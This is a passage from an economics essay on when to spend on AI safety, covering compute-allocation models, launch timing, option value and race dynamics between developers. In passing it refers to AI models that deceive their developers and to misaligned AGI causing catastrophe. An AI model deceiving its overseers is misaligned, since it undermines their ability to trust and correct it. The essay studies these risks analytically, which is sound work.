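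### Why the safety work comes early

When both shares are free to move, the best ratio of safety compute (s) to customer compute (i) follows

$$\frac{s}{i} \;\propto\; \left[\frac{A\,\sigma}{e^{\kappa t+\mu F/2}}\right]^2$$

A is the hazard still ahead, and σ is safety productivity. The denominator measures how much more a given share of compute does for customers as time passes. It grows by κ, or 5.5 percent a month, as the company adds chips, and model improvements roughly triple it over the whole period. The ratio falls because safety compute protects less of the period as time runs out, while customer compute becomes more valuable. Compute growth alone lowers the ratio by more than 10 percent a month.

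Discounting favours waiting, but only slightly. Gan uses a rate of 3 percent a year, and raising it to Weitzman's 6 percent lowers κ from 5.5 to 5.3 percent a month. A discount rate would have to halve the value of services every year to cancel the growth of compute. Stern and Nordhaus could therefore use this model and agree on when the safety work should happen.

The result depends much more on three assumptions. Gan gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, although the monthly flow of services in the model grows about ninefold. If people valued extra services less once they had plenty, taking compute from customers late in the period would harm them less than the model assumes, and the case for early safety work would be weaker.

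Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, perhaps because an AI that beats top experts and is still under control can help to align its successors. Under this assumption, safety research done at the very end does nothing to reduce risk. If some danger remained afterwards, late research would keep part of its value and the ratio would fall more slowly, but it would still fall if safety productivity were constant.

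Finally, safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not on the amount. The company learns as much from a 10 percent share in the first month as in the last, when that share is eight times as much computing. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the total stock, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to do research early, but the shrinking danger ahead and the improving models still would be.

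### What the percentages rest on

The probabilities are judgements, not estimates. The AI Futures Project offered 75 percent "for the sake of example" and guessed that regulation based on outside risk assessments could lower it to around 40 percent. Gan set safety productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the same fall. The AI Futures Project never claimed that a pause would do this, and Gan acknowledges that the choice makes safety research productive.

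The next table shows how much depends on it. The regulator holds safety's share at 14.5 percent, which Gan selected by minimax regret, and the underlying dangers stay the same.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| As in the main case | 75.0% | 58.1% |
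| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Danger continues at its final level afterwards | 99.98% | 99.3% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, tripling its share of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. But the best constant share within the budget is still 14.5 percent in every row, because more safety compute always helps and that share already reaches the limit on the services customers may lose. The regulator chose this limit, and it largely determines the allocation, so someone who distrusts the 51 percent figure can still accept the allocation.

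Some safety research also makes models more capable, which speeds up development and changes what a policy costs. In Gan's tests, not knowing whether safety research has this effect leads to larger mistakes than not knowing how productive it is.

### Taking the compute from capability research

A company could take the extra compute for safety from capability research instead of from customers, which would delay stronger models. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of compute it uses for capability research finishes about four months late. In the main case, the extra time for learning outweighs the added months of state risk, so safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than the same amount taken from customers.

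Taking safety compute from capability research makes the research finish later, and how much that matters depends on what happens to the research compute afterwards. If all of it can go to customers, they lose a lot from a delay and do better to give up some compute now. If none of it can, a delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute too. With the main budget, the choice of whether to slow research changes the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. With a budget six times as large, the best schedule that leaves research alone lowers the chance to 30 percent, and one that also slows research lowers it to 21 percent or less.

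The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research. Above a share of about 64 percent, each cut to capability research causes less delay, and the compute for safety should come from there in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should slow its capability work rather than take more compute from customers. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

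When Gan's best schedules slow research, they mostly slow it at the start. An early cut delays every later model and adds months at levels of ability where state risk is still low. The AI Futures Project wants the slowdown to come later. It criticises fixed compute shares because they add most of their time at lower levels of ability, and it considers extra time more useful later, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can help with safety research.

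Much of this disagreement is about safety productivity, which Gan's main case holds constant. If productivity rises steadily with capability, safety's share of compute could not grow relative to customers' share at any date unless productivity more than tripled over the period. The experiments with automated safety research make a tripling plausible for problems where results can be clearly scored. There is little evidence that stronger AI would help that much with other safety problems.

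The AI Futures Project's example shares would also slow development a lot. If customers get 70 percent of compute and safety gets 25 percent, 5 percent is left for capability research. Gan's equations then imply that the 18 months become about 33, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capability research, which reduces the total to 28 months.

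### Learning first and developing later

A regulator could limit the danger directly instead of limiting what customers lose. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a company can stay under a monthly risk ceiling and still deliver every level of capability no more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

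Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to comply. If it puts all its compute into safety research, and that research is as productive as in Gan's main case, each halving takes 2.9 months and the company needs 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as in the main case, no policy can keep both promises. The true minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the models.

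Gan describes a policy that needs at most 21 percent more productivity than this minimum. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops its models along the original full-speed path, starting late. Waiting reduces the share of compute that development needs. After a year the company has four times as many chips, so development work that would have taken half its chips at the start takes an eighth, and the rest can still be used for safety research.

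If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have had over five years. Customers get nothing for the first two years, but the five-year loss is only 13 percent because compute grows so fast. By month 60 the company in the model has about 1,000 times as much compute as at the start, so most of the services come near the end. If growth slowed, the same two years would be a much larger part of the total. With the productivity of the main case, the company needs to learn for only 7.5 months, and the version with the smallest loss reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent.

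The schedules that left a 51 percent chance of catastrophe reduced five-year services by less than 0.4 percent. Lowering that chance to 8 percent therefore reduces services by at least thirty times as much. Gan doesn't say whether the lower risk is worth the lost services, because this analysis, like one based on a temperature target, doesn't put a value on the harm.

A carbon budget allows higher emissions now if emitters cut them later, but a company can't make up for breaking a monthly risk ceiling by pausing afterwards, because the pause can't undo the danger people have already faced.

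The policy also requires the company to keep to the slower schedule after the learning phase. If it paused for a year and then returned to its usual research share, four times the compute would let it finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the final model by only five months. Bostrom lists such a surge among the ways a pause could backfire. Gan points out that a surge has the advantage of shortening the time the company spends at each dangerous level, but the step risk remains and people have less time to react.

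### Why growth models put safety later

Economists who study existential risk over decades often reach the opposite conclusion about timing. In models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, society divides its researchers between making people richer and making them safer, and moves them towards safety as it grows richer. It does so because the value of life rises relative to consumption, as in Jones's work on AI and growth. With η at 2, someone twice as rich as an American today would give up about twice as large a share of income to remove the same small risk.

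Gan traces the difference to the three assumptions behind the case for early safety compute. In the growth models, richer people value extra consumption less, the danger doesn't end on a fixed date, and safety research isn't measured by its share of compute. The length of the period matters too. At 2 percent growth a year, incomes double in 35 years. Even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, people would be only about 50 percent richer after 18 months, which would give them little reason to postpone safety work until they could better afford it.

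According to Gan, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, shows that faster technological progress can lower total risk if a society would still face risk when its technology stopped advancing. Suppose a society faces a state risk of 0.5 percent a year until it develops better protection. The chance of catastrophe is 26 percent if that takes 60 years and 14 percent if it takes 30. Step risk is the same either way, so the faster society is safer.

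This is compatible with the case for pacing AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner vary the speed of technology as a whole, while Gan's regulator can move compute from capability to safety. In Gan's model, slowing capability research also raises the total hazard if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the main case, because people spend longer with dangerous models and learn too little in the extra time. Whether delay helps therefore depends partly on how productive safety research actually is.

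### When to launch

Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence fairly soon is also about the dangers of waiting, but the danger he has in mind is ordinary death. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

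$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

The limit is 97 percent. It falls to a third if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives. Discounting also lowers it, because most of the extra years are far in the future. With constant death rates before and after launch, a discount rate δ of 3 percent lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If safety work lowers the risk over time, the planner can also wait. Bostrom's assumptions imply that another year is worth waiting if the risk falls by more than

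$$(m_0+\delta)(1-P)-\frac{q_0}{q_1}(m_1+\delta)$$

P is the current risk of a failed launch. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it, and q₁/q₀ is how many times better life is afterwards. The table gives the required fall, in percentage points, when P is 20 percent.

| Quality of life after launch | δ = 0 | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 1.9 | 1.3 |
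| Twice as good | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as good | 2.0 | 4.1 |

An impatient planner is more willing to wait for superintelligence if it only lengthens lives, because the years it would add are distant, but if it also makes life much better, the same planner wants the improvement sooner. A higher δ can therefore move the launch in either direction, whereas in DICE it consistently delays emissions cuts.

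Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching. He gives no evidence for these rates of progress. If they are right, safety work becomes much more productive near the end, which is the main exception to Gan's case for early safety compute.

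Bostrom's paper responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI and regard catastrophe as almost certain. Bostrom's formula also rules out an immediate launch if the risk is above 97 percent, so much of their dispute is about the probability of catastrophe. The length of the delay then depends on how fast safety work lowers that probability.

Bostrom also counts only people alive today. Among them, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting. On the total view, an individual's death before the launch matters much less, because humanity continues. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. With a δ of 0.1 percent and no other threat to humanity, a planner who takes the total view should wait another year whenever that lowers a 20 percent risk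 by at least 0.08 percentage points, even if life after the launch would be far better. For the people in Bostrom's calculation, the risk would have to fall by about 2 points. Forecasters and safety researchers who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about the best launch date if they differ on whether to count future people.

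## Waiting to learn more before spending

A planner who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous can put off spending on safety until better evidence arrives. If the danger proves small, the planner has saved the money. Economists call the gain from keeping this choice open "option value".

### What a postponed decision is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what preserving it is worth. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restated the argument in a two-period model.

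Suppose a dam would earn 10 this decade. After that, it has a 60 percent chance of earning another 50 and a 40 percent chance of causing 40 in damage, because the flooded valley turns out to be valuable. Nobody can remove the dam once it is built. Its later value averages 14, so a planner who works only with averages compares 24 for building now with 14 for building next decade, and builds now.

But if the planner will know by next decade which case holds, they can wait and build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 50, or 30, which is more than building now is worth. The planner who relied on averages undervalued waiting by 16, and this difference is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value.

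The correction doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam earned 20 this decade, building now would be worth 34, and the planner should go ahead even though the decision is permanent. The correction doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the example uses plain averages throughout.

The French economist Claude Henry described the same bias in 1974 as the "irreversibility effect". According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it.

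### Sunk money and accumulated carbon

In the dam example only building is irreversible, but a climate planner makes an irreversible commitment by either spending or waiting. Money spent on equipment that only captures carbon is lost if warming proves mild, and carbon dioxide emitted during the wait stays in the air even if warming proves severe. Kolstad (1996) analyses this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. A planner who expects to learn more might emit less today to avoid permanent damage, or invest less in equipment that could be wasted.

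Adopting a climate policy can mean committing to pay for large cuts over many years, whereas waiting one more year adds only one year's emissions. In models of when to adopt such a policy, like the one in Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, this difference makes the policy's sunk costs matter more than the emissions added by waiting, and more uncertainty tends to favour waiting.

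Later cuts can also make up for some of the delay. If the world emits an extra 200 billion tonnes while it waits, it can emit 10 billion tonnes a year less for the next twenty years. The earlier emissions constrain the planner only when the planner would like to bring emissions below zero and has no cheap way to remove carbon dioxide.

The balance can shift towards early emissions cuts if waiting might cause a catastrophe that later cuts can't reverse. In EZ-Climate, for example, planners cut early partly because bad news does more harm when less time remains. Climate economics therefore has no general rule for whether irreversible climate damage outweighs irreversible spending on cuts. It depends on how much of the damage from waiting the planner can still repair.

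### Waiting for a warning about AI

Spending on AI safety is partly sunk too. If AI proves harmless, methods for catching deceptive models will have little use, although the people who developed them can do other work. An existential catastrophe would also be irreversible, and far worse than wasted spending, but this doesn't determine when to spend, because a planner who waits may still be able to prevent it.

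Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case it will cause a loss of 1,000. A programme costing 30 would halve that loss if it began now. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 500, or 50, so the net gain is 20.

The planner could instead wait for a warning that always comes if the danger is real and never comes otherwise. The planner would then have only a 10 percent chance of paying the 30, an expected cost of 3. If the late programme removes a fraction f of the loss, waiting is worth

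$$0.1\times(1000f-30)=100f-3$$

This is more than 20 only if f is above 0.23. It is therefore still worth waiting for a late programme that removes 25 percent of the loss, half as much as the early one.

The table shows how discounting changes the 23 percent figure. The warning comes halfway to the date of the loss, and the planner discounts both the loss and the cost of the late programme.

| Discount rate | Loss in 2 years: share the late programme must remove | Loss in 10 years: share the late programme must remove | Loss in 10 years: net gain from starting now |
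|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23% | 20 |
| 1% | 22% | 20% | 15 |
| 3% | 21% | 13% | 7 |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.7 |

A higher discount rate favours waiting, because it lowers the present value of preventing the loss but not the cost of a programme that starts today. The rate hardly matters if the loss is two years away. If the loss is ten years away and the rate is 5 percent, the benefit of starting now barely exceeds the cost, so even a weak programme started later is better.

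The probability of danger has a large effect on whether to wait, however far off the danger is. Without discounting, a planner who puts the probability at 20 percent should wait only if the late programme would remove more than 38 percent of the loss. That threshold rises to 47 percent if the probability is 50 percent, and falls to 3 percent if the probability is 5 percent, because starting now then costs more than it saves.

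Pure time preference can also matter by changing the size of the loss. On the total view, as described earlier, lowering δ from 1.5 to 0.1 percent can make survival 15 times as valuable. If the loss is 15,000 instead of 1,000, the late programme would have to remove 48 percent, because the money saved by waiting is very small compared with what a weaker programme would fail to protect.

This differs from the earlier case of a safety fund choosing between this year and next, where δ had little effect. That fund had no other use for its money, so it would gain nothing from learning that the danger wasn't real. In this example, such a fund should wait only if the late programme would remove more than the early one's 50 percent. A government that could spend the 30 on hospitals has more reason to wait.

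### Whether the warning would come in time

A real warning may come too late or not at all. If it came in time in only half of the cases where the danger was real, the late programme would have to remove 43 percent of the loss for waiting to be as good as starting now. If it came in time in only 40 percent of those cases, starting now would be better even if delay did not weaken the programme. False alarms matter less than missed warnings. If a warning that never missed a real danger also sounded in a fifth of the cases where AI was safe, the required share would rise from 23 to 28 percent.

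Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, caution that governments may have to make important decisions before uncertainty about advanced AI resolves. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if such AI arrives in the late 2020s.

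These events would be evidence of capability rather than danger, so they would be a less reliable warning than the one in the example. A planner who waits for proof that a capable model is also uncontrollable may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

Both sides of the AI policy debate appeal to option value. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments that legislate for every innovation risk getting the rules wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity early, because it will probably be too late for a proportionate response once the risks are unmistakable. A government could follow both recommendations by hiring and training inspectors now and leaving detailed rules until later.

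The example also assumed that the warning was free. Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information arrives with time whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann accept that someone usually has to pay for it. Learning whether a valley's plants have medical uses takes a research programme, though it doesn't require building a dam. Tests of whether AI models deceive their developers likewise need staff and computing power. In Gan's model, part of the growth in safety knowledge depends on compute set aside for it, and the productivity of that compute is unknown.

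Suppose the late programme will remove only 15 percent of the loss if nobody spends anything now. Waiting is then worth 12, less than the 20 from starting now. But suppose the planner can spend 5 now on tests and training, which keep the warning reliable and allow the late programme to remove 35 percent. That plan is worth 35 − 3 − 5, or 27, more than either alternative. Most of its cost comes later, if at all, so it isn't front-loaded. The early 5 is still essential, because without it the late programme would remove too little of the loss to justify waiting.

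### Learning as AI spreads

Society can also keep its options open by adopting AI gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In its worked example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

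The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, to 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty. The best plan is therefore to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the harm would be smallest, and to speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

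If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the potential damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years of delay matter less. Both effects favor later adoption, but sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

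In this model, a planner with a lower discount rate adopts the technology more slowly, because the damage would be permanent. If the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that full adoption takes about 61 years with a discount rate of 3 percent, 43 years with 4 percent and 31 years with 6 percent. The model can't use Stern's 1.4 percent, because the value of the future becomes infinite when the technology improves faster than the planner discounts.

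Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they note that early adoption might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In his two-period model, wider use of AI makes a harm more likely to be discovered.

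Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 per period but, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 40 per period. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, assuming no discounting.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
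| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 30 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period. But people also learn whether AI is harmful, and they have a 70 percent chance of going on to gain 10 safely. The total is a gain of 5 on average, so adoption is worthwhile as an experiment if people can reverse it. If they can't, optimists should adopt more slowly than they otherwise would, while mild pessimists should adopt a little to learn.

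Laboratory tests can reveal harm without wide use, which removes this reason to hurry. But Gans points out that such tests can miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour, as might happen with AI in schools. His argument works well for misinformation or lost jobs, which a society can observe and respond to, but it fails for a harm that nobody survives or one that appears only in models more capable than those in use.

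### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a developer learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and it can't reverse an expansion. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator has to choose a rule without knowing what the developer will learn or exactly how the developer's interests differ from its own.

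Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns. A regulator might allow 100,000 users this month and a million the next if no sign of harm appears. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

A developer cannot expand past the cap, but the regulator can let it go slower without knowing why. A developer that slows down probably has private reasons for caution, and because it is more willing to take risks than society is, evidence that worries it should worry society even more. Taxing expansion below the cap would give no better guarantee. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon.

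*Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that without a robust rule the worst outcome can be arbitrarily bad. But the guarantee assumes that the regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, and the regulator needs that estimate to set the cap. A regulator who starts with 1 percent will set a looser cap than one who starts with 20 percent.

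Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the result to safety work that takes time. If a dangerous technology can become safe while society waits, but does so less easily at large scale, slower expansion has a second benefit. The speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator also needs to know how quickly the safety work succeeds.

### When a rival may move first

Their model has a single developer. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer in a race may gain nothing from waiting. In Tan's model, two developers compete to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever deployed it.

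Suppose the AI is safe with a probability of 80 percent, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000. If the prize is V, the two developers can expect

$$\text{Leader}=0.8V-200-10,\qquad \text{Follower}=-200$$

The expected loss of 200 is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the developer prefers. Each would rather deploy first if the prize is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile for the leader only above 262.5, and for the two together only above 512.5. Between 12.5 and 262.5, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, the lower bound of the region would stay at 12.5 and the upper bound would rise to 2,512.5.

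A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's is even more eager to deploy first. If it puts the rival's chance of being safe at 79 percent instead of 80, it prefers to deploy first however small the prize. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan concludes that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. So a warning that would be valuable to a single planner could have little effect on competing developers.

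The result depends on the follower facing the same 20 percent risk if it holds back. That is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy anyway. But if one developer's restraint led the other to wait, or gave both time to make the AI safer, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research institute RAND, in which developers decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first.

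Tan suggests two ways to make waiting worthwhile again. One is to make the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. In the example, a liability of 2,000, twice one developer's loss from a catastrophe, would raise the leader's threshold to 512.5. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could put up twice the losses from global ruin in advance, though a smaller sum would still discourage some deployments. The other is to share the prize. Removing the pressure to deploy too early would require giving the follower about 49 percent of it.

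Monitoring can also help, because a developer who can verify that its rival is years from deployment can wait for better evidence. When deployment is near, the same information could prompt the lagging developer to deploy an unsafe system before it loses the race, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.
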